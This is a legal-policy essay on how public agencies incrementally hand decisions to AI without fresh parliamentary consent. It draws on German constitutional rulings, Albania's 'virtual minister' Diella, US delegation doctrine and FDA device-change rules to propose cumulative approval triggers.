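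Agencies thus seem to avoid the requirements more often by relabelling systems than by using waivers. That is understandable, since relabelling removes the requirement altogether, and the agency does not have to admit that a risky system lacks a safeguard. Some of the new labels are probably right. For example, an office assistant that drafts emails does not normally decide anybody's rights. Still, the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the strict rules apply to it.

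Congress approved the requirement to publish these lists, and it approves agencies' budgets. But the safeguards come from an OMB memorandum, which a later administration can rewrite without a vote in Congress, as the change of definition shows. Neither the reporting rules nor the memorandum requires an agency to ask Congress before it adopts a particular system, moves it from pilot to daily use, or reclassifies it into a lower category.

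The lists also have gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies confirm once a year that they use certain common commercial AI products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to give even that confirmation.

The main weakness of counting entries to track authority is that one entry may stand for a trial with ten users or for a system that settles a million claims a year. The number of entries can therefore double while officials still decide nearly everything, or stay the same while they decide less and less.

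### How often do officials overrule the advice?

A better measure would be how often officials depart from the result the system proposes. The research is scattered, and some of the best-known examples involve simpler software than today's AI.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Parliament had approved the profiling in a statute but left a minister to specify the data the program would use. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the statute itself had to specify the data, and the government ended the scheme the next year.

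Officials do not always defer so readily. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a computer-generated risk score to help them decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. In experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's.

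The contrast suggests that working conditions matter more than a general human tendency to trust machines. The American screeners had their own evidence to compare with the score. A clerk with a queue of people waiting and no separate information has little basis for disagreeing with a score.

If officials rarely disagree with the program, it may be right nearly every time, or they may have stopped checking. The Bundestag's record of approving every flexibility clause measure that the EU adopted is similarly ambiguous. An agency could find out by giving officials a sample of cases without the AI's suggestion and comparing the results. This test becomes more important as systems improve, because officials who rarely find a mistake get little practice in looking for one.

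### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The state's information technology agency had first built it as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Rama gave Diella responsibility for public procurement, a field with a history of corruption, and promised to move decisions on tenders from the ministries to Diella step by step.

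Diella's role rests on presidential decrees. Decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and its second article also gave him responsibility "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in The Independent's translation. Decree no. 333 of 15 September appointed the cabinet. Journalists disagreed about the decrees' effect. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that they created a virtual ministry, while DW pointed out that Diella was not listed separately among the appointments and that the constitution allows only natural persons as ministers.

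Parliament voted on the new government on 18 September, and Rama's cabinet took office. During the debate, opposition leader Sali Berisha asked who would control Diella, according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV. Members voted on the cabinet as a whole, so those who supported the government but opposed the virtual minister could not vote on that appointment separately. The vote therefore hardly counts as parliamentary approval for an AI system to decide tenders.

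Thirty-nine opposition members challenged parts of both decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers without a basis in the constitution or the law (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the application by a majority.

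The announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed in full, first states a principle. The use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and cannot change who is responsible for them. The judges then went through three kinds of case that they might have been able to hear:

- They can review general rules, but this provision affected only the prime minister and created no new powers.
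- They can settle disputes between state institutions, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute.
- They can examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges' description of Diella as a computer program without legal capacity that serves as a tool for processing procurement data. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

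The majority's view makes legal sense. Giving software a title does not make it an office-holder, and the ruling should help a bidder who can show that Diella, rather than an authorised official, chose the winner. But the ruling does not settle what happens if an official signs every result the system produces. Formally, that official has made the decision, no power has been transferred, and parliament has nothing to approve.

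The decrees remain in force, and Rama was still promoting Diella at the United Nations in late September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By then, prosecutors were investigating alleged tender rigging at the agency that developed the system, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. The actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella has sued, saying she never agreed to this, according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026).

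Albania is an unusual case because the government publicized the step by announcing the software as a new minister, which gave the opposition something to attack. Most agencies that let software evaluate bids make no such announcement.

### Seven steps of nine points

In this example with invented figures, an agency decides 100,000 housing benefit claims a year. By law it needs parliament's approval for any change that raises the share of claims settled by AI by more than 10 percentage points. A claim counts as settled by AI if the system's result becomes the decision without an official examining the case. The agency makes seven changes over several years, each adding 9 points.

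| Step | What changes | Share settled by AI |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | AI ranks claims by risk, and the agency pays the safest group without a check | 9% |
| 2 | For simple renewals, the AI's answer stands unless an official objects within two days | 18% |
| 3 | The value limit for these automatic answers rises from €500 to €1,000 a month | 27% |
| 4 | A model update makes the system confident enough to answer more claims | 36% |
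| 5 | Automatic answers now also cover first-time claims | 45% |
| 6 | The value limit rises to €2,000 a month | 54% |
| 7 | Another model update | 63% |

Officials now examine 37,000 claims instead of 100,000, and the agency has never needed approval. If it had proposed the whole change at once, parliament would have had to vote. A rule that added up all changes since the last approval would have required a vote at the second step.

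Nobody in this example has to be trying to avoid parliament. A team leader introduces the ranking, the finance department raises the value limits, and the supplier updates the model, perhaps without knowing that the agency has a threshold. Each can honestly call their own change minor. An agency that did want to avoid a vote could get the same result by splitting one large plan into pieces.

Each step covers the same number of percentage points, but later steps take a larger share of the work officials still do. The first removes 9% of the claims they examine, and the last removes 9,000 of the remaining 46,000, or about 20%. Setting the limit as a share of the remaining human work would slow the process but not stop it. If each change removed 9% of the claims officials still examined, a 10% limit would never apply, and after seven changes they would examine about 52% (0.91^7) of the original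 number.

A share of 63% is not harmful in itself. Claimants with simple cases may get their money sooner, and officials may have more time for hard ones. Parliament might gladly have approved the whole plan, but it never had the chance to set conditions it might have wanted, such as requiring that anyone refused by the system can speak to a person.

The share can also rise without any change that a rule could catch. Suppose officials still open the remaining 37,000 files but, after years of good suggestions from the system, approve each suggestion within seconds. The agency's figures would still show human decisions. Only a record of how long officials spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the system would reveal the change. An American agency could go through all seven steps and this one and still report a single use of AI.

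## Does the court's argument hold for AI delegation?

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Treaty of Lisbon* (2009) dealt with treaty changes that need no ratification. Similarly, a public body can, without a new statute, change who decides cases in practice. But applying the court's reasoning to AI is an analogy, not German law.

*Automated data analysis* (2023), a later ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, makes the comparison more concrete. It concerns police software in Hesse and Hamburg. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, explains that Hesse used only a conventional algorithm, but the state's law was broad enough to allow AI. The judges therefore set their standards as if the police would use AI, which had not come before the court until then.

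### Does the role grow after consent?

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir that searches several police databases at once. The police were already using it when the state parliament passed a law for it in 2018. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and officers used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, the aim was to prevent future crimes rather than to avert a particular danger. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019, but its police had not used it when the court ruled, so consent alone does not make a system's role grow.

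The Lisbon judges expected institutions to expand their powers on their own, whereas most of the pressure to give software a larger role comes from the people around it. Backlogs and budget cuts can push a benefits office to delegate more, even without the competition between firms that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The software's supplier may also earn more when the office uses it more.

Self-learning systems are the closest AI equivalent to a body that sets its own limits. The Federal Constitutional Court warned that such systems can refine or create the profiles police use to find suspects, and can move so far from their original programming that state oversight becomes impossible. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, sees a similar problem in a federal draft law on biometric searches and data analysis in criminal investigations, arguing that technology increasingly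 helps determine which patterns count as suspicious. But the police can switch off a system, whereas no member state can shut down the Court of Justice. The premise holds for AI as a description of how agencies tend to behave, but software cannot extend its own legal authority.

### What could the legislature foresee?

Before approving the Lisbon Treaty, members of parliament could at least look up how majority voting works. A legislature that permits "automated data analysis" knows much less about what it is permitting, because the same words will cover whatever later software can do. Suppose a law lets AI "prepare" decisions on housing benefit. When the law passes, the system sorts documents. Five years later, under the same wording, it writes a complete decision with reasons, and an official only has to sign.

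Hamburg's lawmakers tried to avoid this problem by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that they did not want self-learning algorithms. The judges found no significant difference between the two words. They also rejected the argument that existing technology limited what the police could do, because they assessed the law by everything it would permit, including with future technology, rather than by what the police intended.

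The court responded to a similar worry differently in 2009 and 2023. In 2009 it accepted open-ended clauses if parliament voted again before each use, while in 2023 it required the statute to set the limits from the start. If police want to analyse data before any identifiable danger exists, the statute must restrict the data and the degree of automation, and must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The authorities may settle technical details but must publish them. A police force that wants to go further needs a new law, so a narrow statute can lead to a second vote without any special approval procedure.

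This is a serious argument against inventing a new duty for AI. But the 2023 ruling protects people's right to control the use of their personal data, and its strictest requirements apply to intrusive police analysis. A benefits office therefore does not necessarily need an equally narrow statute before it uses software to rank claims.

Lawmakers have also done less with the ruling than they could have. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, do not understand why legislatures have made so little use of the limits the court showed them, especially limits on which data police may include. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wide variety of new federal and state rules. GFF, the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, has two further complaints pending, against laws in Bavaria and again in Hesse. A second vote lets a parliament restrict a system,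 but the majority may prefer to give the police what they ask for.

### Do officials see what they are giving up?

The Lisbon court doubted that governments notice what they give up. That argument was weak when applied to ministers with expert staff. It is more convincing for AI delegation, because each team in an agency may know only about its own change, as in the housing benefit example.

The hearing on the Hessian platform gives some evidence. Under German law, police may generally reuse data only within limits set by the purpose for which they collected it. Even the people running and supervising the platform were unsure whether this rule restricted its use of case files, which include data on witnesses and people in traffic accidents. The state's data protection officer had assumed in writing that the rule did not restrict this use, but at the hearing agreed with the interior ministry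 that it did. The law also required police to label their data, with broad exceptions, but everyone who addressed the point said nobody did so in practice.

Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, draws the constitutional conclusion that a government can answer to parliament only if it understands how the products it uses work. If the government lacks that knowledge, parliament can still summon a minister, but the minister can explain little.

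Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, describe a loss that is even harder to notice. Software that makes police work more efficient can remove bureaucratic friction that served as a check. For example, an officer who has to ask another department for a file must give a reason, and a colleague can refuse. If a platform displays the file immediately, the officer gives no reason and no colleague can refuse, but to the officer the change looks like a pure improvement.

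Officials may also lose control within a single case. A statement submitted to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, explains that people who see a suggested result adjust it too little and tend to recall information that fits it. An official may therefore adopt an AI's proposal without first working out their own answer. The evidence from experiments and field studies is mixed, since Polish clerks and American call screeners behaved differently. But even a sceptical official can reject only the suggestions that appear on the screen. Trapp (2026), in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, asks what changes when software helps determine what the state sees at all.

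### Is silence a fair sign of consent?

Under the general passerelle clause, a parliament that stays silent has at least received the proposal and had six months to object. With AI delegation, parliament often receives no proposal. Hesse, for example, bought Gotham the year before the state parliament passed legislation for it.

A more recent bill in the same state, the Hessischer Landtag's *Hessisches KI-Verwaltungsgesetz*, suggests that the problem continued. According to its explanatory text, the police, the tax administration and researchers use AI that is not always subject to democratic control, and technology has clearly advanced faster than regulation. The bill's sponsors were arguing for a new law, so this is an advocate's description rather than a measurement.

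Parliaments vote every year on agencies' budgets, but those votes are weak evidence of consent to how much agencies delegate to AI. A budget line gives the price of a system but usually not how many decisions it settles. An agency can also greatly expand a system's role without spending more, for instance by changing a default setting.

The Lisbon court's rule that parliament's silence must block a step would be extreme if applied to AI delegation. A large agency may change its software every week, and most changes do not affect who decides. If each change needed a vote, the agency could not even repair a fault. The court is right that silence is very weak evidence of what parliament wants, but its remedy can only apply to a small number of important changes.

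### Is parliament the right body?

German constitutional law already has a way to sort important questions from minor ones. Under the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitslehre*), parliament must itself decide the fundamental questions in an area and may not leave them to the executive. *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), lists the criteria. The most important is how severely a measure affects fundamental rights. Lawyers also consider how many people it affects, how long its effects last, what it costs and whether it changes the structure of the state. In the court's view, political controversy about a measure does not make it essential.

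School law shows how the doctrine works. Expelling a pupil, especially from a whole type of school, is so serious that parliament must set the conditions itself. Making a pupil repeat a year is less serious, so the education ministry may write the rules. The judges added that parliament would be overwhelmed if it had to regulate every such case. In 1998 the court held that the reform of German spelling did not need its own statute, even though schools would teach the new rules to every child.

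By these criteria, letting AI refuse housing benefit is probably essential, because refusals affect many people and can cost someone their home. Choosing between two versions of a model is usually not essential. But the doctrine classifies one measure at a time, and each of the seven small steps in the housing benefit example could look inessential, like making a pupil repeat a year. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concede that no clear boundary exists. They also list parliament's limited expertise and capacity as reasons to leave a matter to the executive, particularly where the facts change fast, as they do with AI.

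That objection is strong if parliament has to judge a model's accuracy, but much weaker if parliament decides whether people whose claims are refused automatically can have an official reconsider them, or what share of claims may go without human examination. Members need reliable information to decide such questions, but they do not need to understand how a neural network works.

### Kalkar: a technology parliament may have to revisit

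The Federal Constitutional Court applied the doctrine to a technology in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The appeals court thought a reactor with such far-reaching consequences needed a more specific decision by parliament than the general Atomic Energy Act, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

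The judges held that the choice for or against nuclear energy was essential and that parliament had made it by passing the Act. Parliament did not also have to approve each type of reactor. It did not have to write fixed safety standards either, because the Act's reference to the state of science and technology would let the authorities raise the standard as knowledge improved, and the executive was better equipped to make such adjustments. The judges also rejected the idea that democracy gives parliament a monopoly on important decisions, because the government has democratic legitimacy of its own.

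The decision as described so far favours leaving AI to the agencies. But the judges added that the constitution may require the legislature to re-examine a decision if unforeseen developments cast doubt on its basis. They also said that all state organs must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. Parliament therefore remains responsible for a technology after passing the law, much as the court later held for the EU in its Lisbon judgment.

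The three rulings differ in what makes parliament act and in what happens if it doesn't.

| Ruling | When parliament must act | If parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kalkar, 1978 | When unforeseen developments call its decision into question | The permission continues |
| Lisbon, 2009 | Before governments take a listed step | The German government may not agree |
| Police data, 2023 | Before police go beyond the limits in the statute | The wider use stays unlawful |

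Kalkar's version is the easiest to transfer to AI because it already concerns a domestic technology. It is also the weakest, because the judges left it mainly to the political organs to decide whether a danger had become likely enough to require action. A parliament that isn't paying attention can always believe that action is not yet required.

The judges were also less concerned about Kalkar because it was a prototype. Building it did not commit Germany to using breeder reactors on an industrial scale, and parliament would decide on that in the 1990s at the earliest. Agencies make the same argument for pilot projects. But unlike a reactor, which stays a single building, a software pilot can spread to every office within days, so the agency may never have to ask parliament before expanding it.

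Parliament never had to make the larger decision. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never received its operating licence because the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991 because the operator could not avoid the licensing requirement, not because parliament re-examined its earlier choice. Most AI systems in public offices need no comparable licence from an outside authority.

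### Software without legal powers

The EU can adopt laws that bind people in Germany, but an AI system has no legal powers. Its output has legal effect only because a public authority adopts it. German courts can annul the authority's decision without asking anyone abroad, so they avoid the conflict with the Court of Justice over who has the last word. Albania's constitutional judges relied on a similar point when they treated the virtual minister as a tool.

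Because of this difference, the ban on giving away the competence to decide on one's own competences does not literally apply to software. The difference matters less for the democratic part of the argument. The Lisbon court wanted voters to be able to trace a decision to representatives they could hold responsible. If officials sign whatever the system proposes, voters can tell from the signature which office is responsible, but not who weighed the case.

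The company that supplies the software also has interests of its own. Kelber (2026), formerly Germany's federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* that platforms such as Palantir's shift power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private firms. Kelber wants open systems that outsiders can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Such systems would reduce dependence on one supplier, but officials could defer to them just as easily.

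### Can a legislature take the work back?

The strongest objection to the analogy is that a parliament can end the use of AI by ordinary statute. Germany cannot regain a lost Council veto on its own, but it could stop using AI in its benefit offices with a simple majority. Poland and Australia did end automated schemes. If consent is that easy to revoke, parliament has less need to renew it.

Germany's nuclear policy partly supports the objection. Parliament decided on a phase-out in 2002, extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years in 2010, and reversed itself after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that lawmakers could speed up the exit even without new findings about the danger. But the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Pressemeldung BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* records that parliament had until 30 June 2018 to pass new rules for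 the companies' losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of the companies about €2.4 billion. Replacing AI in a benefits office would also require trained people, whereas other power stations could replace the nuclear electricity.

Suppose one official can decide 500 housing benefit claims a year. An agency with 100,000 claims then needs 200 officials. If AI settles 63,000 of those claims, the agency needs only 74. Once it has cut its staff to that number, parliament can still vote to withdraw the system, but the agency must then find and train 126 people while claims pile up. A finance minister might therefore block the withdrawal, even though no other state can veto it.

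Staff who remain may also have lost practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to begin even before automation, because organisations stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. They infer this from incentives and do not measure it. Some of the best measurements come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed, and the result may not apply to claims officials. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and their detection rate fell within months.

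Police software can create a similar dependence through its technology. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff write that Palantir's products quickly become indispensable wherever police use them, whatever country the supplier comes from. Esposito and Egbert (2026) explain in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* that police accept this because their own computer systems are complex and have grown over many years, while a platform offers a finished solution. New structures then develop around the platform, so leaving it means replacing more than one program.

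The right to withdraw weakens the case for a strict approval duty in the early stages, when an agency can return to its old procedure within weeks. It weakens that case much less once the staff who ran the old procedure have left, and parliament can easily miss this change.

### No article marks the transfer

A passerelle decision has a date and a text, so the Bundestag knows when to vote. German administrative law has one comparable marker for automation. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Guckelberger discusses, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. The provision need not be a statute, so a ministry can sometimes issue it without asking parliament.

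An agency can stay outside this rule by having an official confirm each result. Djeffal's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* treats such decision support separately from automated procedure, under the heading "Terra Incognita". The rule therefore applies only at the last stage of delegation, and much of the shift can happen before then. Lawmakers could choose an earlier point, such as signing a contract or moving from pilot to daily use, but any choice would be partly arbitrary. Treaty clauses have an advantage here because governments drew the lines themselves.

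The Lisbon argument applies even less to private firms, because it concerns the transfer of public power. If a bank lets AI decide who gets a loan, it hands over a decision that parliament never made. An approval requirement for government agencies would not cover such decisions, even though Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the pressure on governments to come from the economy.

Kalkar offers a partial answer, because the state controlled nuclear technology through licences, regardless of who ran the plant. Parliament can likewise regulate how banks or employers use AI, and the duty the judges set out, to recognise dangers in time, would be a reason to examine that use. However, this is ordinary legislation, and calling it the return of a delegated power would be misleading.

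### American limits on delegation

The United States has related doctrines, but they offer less support for repeated approval. A 1928 Supreme Court decision requires a statute that delegates power to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down statutes for giving the executive too much freedom. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the scheme's financial needs and a federal commission sets the charge. Under the commission's rules, the proposed charge counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. An agency that lets an AI's answer stand unless an official objects could try to rely on that case, although the Court stressed that the company was subordinate to the commission.

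*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) applied the delegation doctrine to AI and concluded that agencies can use machine learning within existing limits. Part of the reason was that programmers must give an algorithm a mathematically precise goal, which is clearer than many statutes. That argument works well for a program trained to predict one thing, but less well for today's general-purpose models, which an agency may direct with a page of ordinary instructions. The other American comparisons here are inferences from the doctrines, not rulings about AI.

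Under the major questions doctrine, a US agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to power plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It resembles the essential-matters doctrine, but it mainly constrains agencies that claim a surprising new power. An office that replaces clerks with software still decides the same benefit claims under the same statute, so it can argue that it has claimed no new power.

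*INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits the form any approval could take. A statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel the attorney general's decision to let a foreigner stay in the country. The House of Representatives used this power against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Supreme Court struck the power down because a measure that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had put such vetoes into nearly 200 statutes to keep some control over the powers it delegated.

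After *Chadha*, a simple resolution like those the Bundestag passes for some passerelle clauses could not bind an American agency. Congress can still cancel a new regulation under a 1996 law, but only by a measure that the president may veto, and if Congress does nothing, the regulation stands. The proposed REINS Act would reverse this for regulations with large economic effects by requiring approval by both houses and the president's signature. The House passed versions of it several times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate did not. Even under that bill, Congress would judge each regulation separately, and an agency that changes a setting in its claims software usually issues no regulation.

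## What would a continuing approval duty for AI require?

A duty of continuing approval for AI would have to specify which changes need a vote, what an agency may do until parliament votes, and when an approval expires. No legislature appears to have written such a duty for its own agencies. But most of the parts exist in the German Act on EU powers and in the rules for products that manufacturers keep changing after a regulator has cleared them.

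### A list of changes, with refusal as the default

The German Act applies to a list of treaty articles. A list for AI would have to describe what a system does, since models and suppliers change too fast to list by name. Parliament might require a vote before an agency lets software refuse an application, accepts the software's answers without an official examining the case, or uses it for a new group of claimants.

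In the housing benefit example, this list would cover the first automatic payments, the automatic answers for renewals and the extension to first-time claims. It would miss both increases in the value limit and both model updates, which together account for 36 of the 63 percentage points. A list works well for new kinds of delegation but poorly for growth in an existing kind.

Without parliament's approval, a German minister must vote no. The equivalent for an agency is to continue at the level parliament last approved. American law on medical devices has a similar default. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer may not sell a changed device that needs new clearance until it has that clearance. Meanwhile, it may introduce other changes that do not depend on the one under review. The same exception would let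 a benefits office repair a fault while parliament was still debating a higher value limit.

### What members would need to know

The German government must inform parliament of matters under the Act "as early as possible, continuously and, as a rule, in writing", in the Bundestag's translation. An agency that uses AI would need a comparable duty, and a public register of what it reports. For each system, the register could show the share of cases it settles, how often officials depart from its proposals, how many staff could do the work without it, and the level parliament last approved.

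The EU's 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, already requires companies to register high-risk systems in a European database. But CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper on regulation, points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. The provider may not know much about how its customers use a general-purpose model. The duty to notify parliament therefore has to rest with the agency, which knows its own settings. Its contract would have to require the supplier to announce model updates, or the agency could miss them too.

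A register also needs readers with a motive to use it. The governing majority seldom has that motive, so the German Act lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members force a lawsuit over subsidiarity. The same fraction can force the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and demand files. For AI, a quarter of the members could have the right to a debate and a recorded vote on any entry in the register. The majority could still approve the system, but it would have to defend its decision in public. Parliament would probably want a yearly limit on such requests, since an opposition could otherwise fill the timetable with them.

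### Counting change since the last approval

A cumulative trigger covers growth that a list misses. Under the rule in this table, the housing benefit agency needs a parliamentary vote before any change that would raise the AI's share more than 10 percentage points above the last approved level. The approved level starts at zero, and parliament grants every request.

| Step | Share settled by AI | Rise since the last approved level | Vote |
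|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9 points | No |
| 2 | 18% | 18 points | Yes |
| 3 | 27% | 9 points | No |
| 4 | 36% | 18 points | Yes |
| 5 | 45% | 9 points | No |
| 6 | 54% | 18 points | Yes |
| 7 | 63% | 9 points | No |

Parliament votes three times, at 18, 36 and 54%. It would never vote under a rule based only on the size of each step, and it would vote seven times if every change needed approval.

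The trigger also removes the reward for splitting a plan into pieces. If the agency moved one point at a time, it would need five votes instead of three, at 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55%. If it proposed the whole increase to 63% at once, it would need only one. An agency that wants fewer votes in parliament therefore has a reason to present its full plan.

American medical device law uses a cumulative trigger of this kind. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it should compare the new version with the last version the FDA cleared, not with the version just before the change. If the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must apply for clearance again. The FDA guidance covers physical devices, and a separate document covers software changes. The guidance sets no numerical limit on total change, so a cumulative rule can work without a single unit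 of measurement. The drawback is that manufacturers judge their own changes, though they must keep records that inspectors can demand.

Some AI developers have written similar counts into their safety policies. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full new assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) of the last model assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. These counts track what a model can probably do, not how much people let it decide. The companies can also change them without a legislature's approval, and both have since revised their policies.

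The percentage in the housing example counts a refusal that could lead to someone losing their home the same as a routine renewal, so parliament might want a separate, lower limit for refusals. It also leaves out cases in which officials confirm a result without reading the file, so auditors would still have to check for those.

Counting each system separately can miss changes that spread from one to another. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital with four linked AI systems. The first rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first system's supplier recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed their software. In a benefits office, a new risk score could likewise change which claims a second system refuses.

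### How far a chain of approvals can drift

The count restarts after each vote, so when parliament votes at 54%, members are deciding whether to go up from 36%. Nothing requires them to compare 54% with the 0% at which the agency began. Decades of American medical device clearances show what can happen when each approval refers only to earlier approvals.

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, and usually does not need a clinical trial. The FDA may have cleared the predicate itself by comparison with an older device. Researchers call the gradual departure from the original device "predicate creep". *Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example that began in 1995, when the FDA cleared a computerised test for illicit drugs.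 That test was the predicate for software, cleared in 2005, that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. The software was then the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a cancer started. All three compare a sample with a database but have little else in common.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one earlier device as its predicate but had 33 ancestors, over an average of seven generations. Where the records went back far enough, the chains ended in meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe or worked. Twelve of the 74 meshes with usable records descended from one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled over serious flaws in design or material. The study shows that a later recall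 does not by itself reopen the clearances that relied on the recalled mesh, but it does not show that the twelve inherited those flaws.

Larger changes can come from combining several predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found that the ancestry of one surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, contained 50 different devices from 15 FDA product categories, including operating tables and surgical gauze. A new category is a sign that something has changed, but it doesn't prove that the new device is unsafe, and the robot's manufacturer probably did further testing.

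AI devices are now part of these chains. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024. The 510(k) devices among them had 141 different main predicates, 50 of which used no machine learning. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identifies three AI products for intensive care whose predicates were meant for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

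A legislature could limit this kind of drift with fairly little effort. Each request could include both the total change since the original law and the change since the last vote. Parliament could also require a full review from the beginning after, say, every third approval. Members voting at 54% would then have to say whether they would have accepted that level at the start.

### Changes approved in advance

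Manufacturers of AI devices can also ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. A predetermined change control plan describes which modifications the manufacturer may make, how it will test them and what results they must reach. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under such a plan without a new application. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and the makers had to check that it performed no worse for particular groups of patients.

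A parliament could do something similar for the housing benefit agency. At the second step, it could allow growth to 63% as long as error rates stay below a fixed limit and an official reviews every refusal. That would replace three votes with one. A plan with a ceiling and published tests would partly meet the Lisbon judges' objection to consent in the abstract, but a vague plan to "improve automation over time" would not.

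Plans work only for foreseeable changes. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI, and that how much freedom a plan gives manufacturers depends on what the regulator will accept. Few manufacturers used plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 authorisations of 2024, the year the FDA's guiding principles on such plans appeared.

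The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. For most public-sector uses, including decisions on benefits, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

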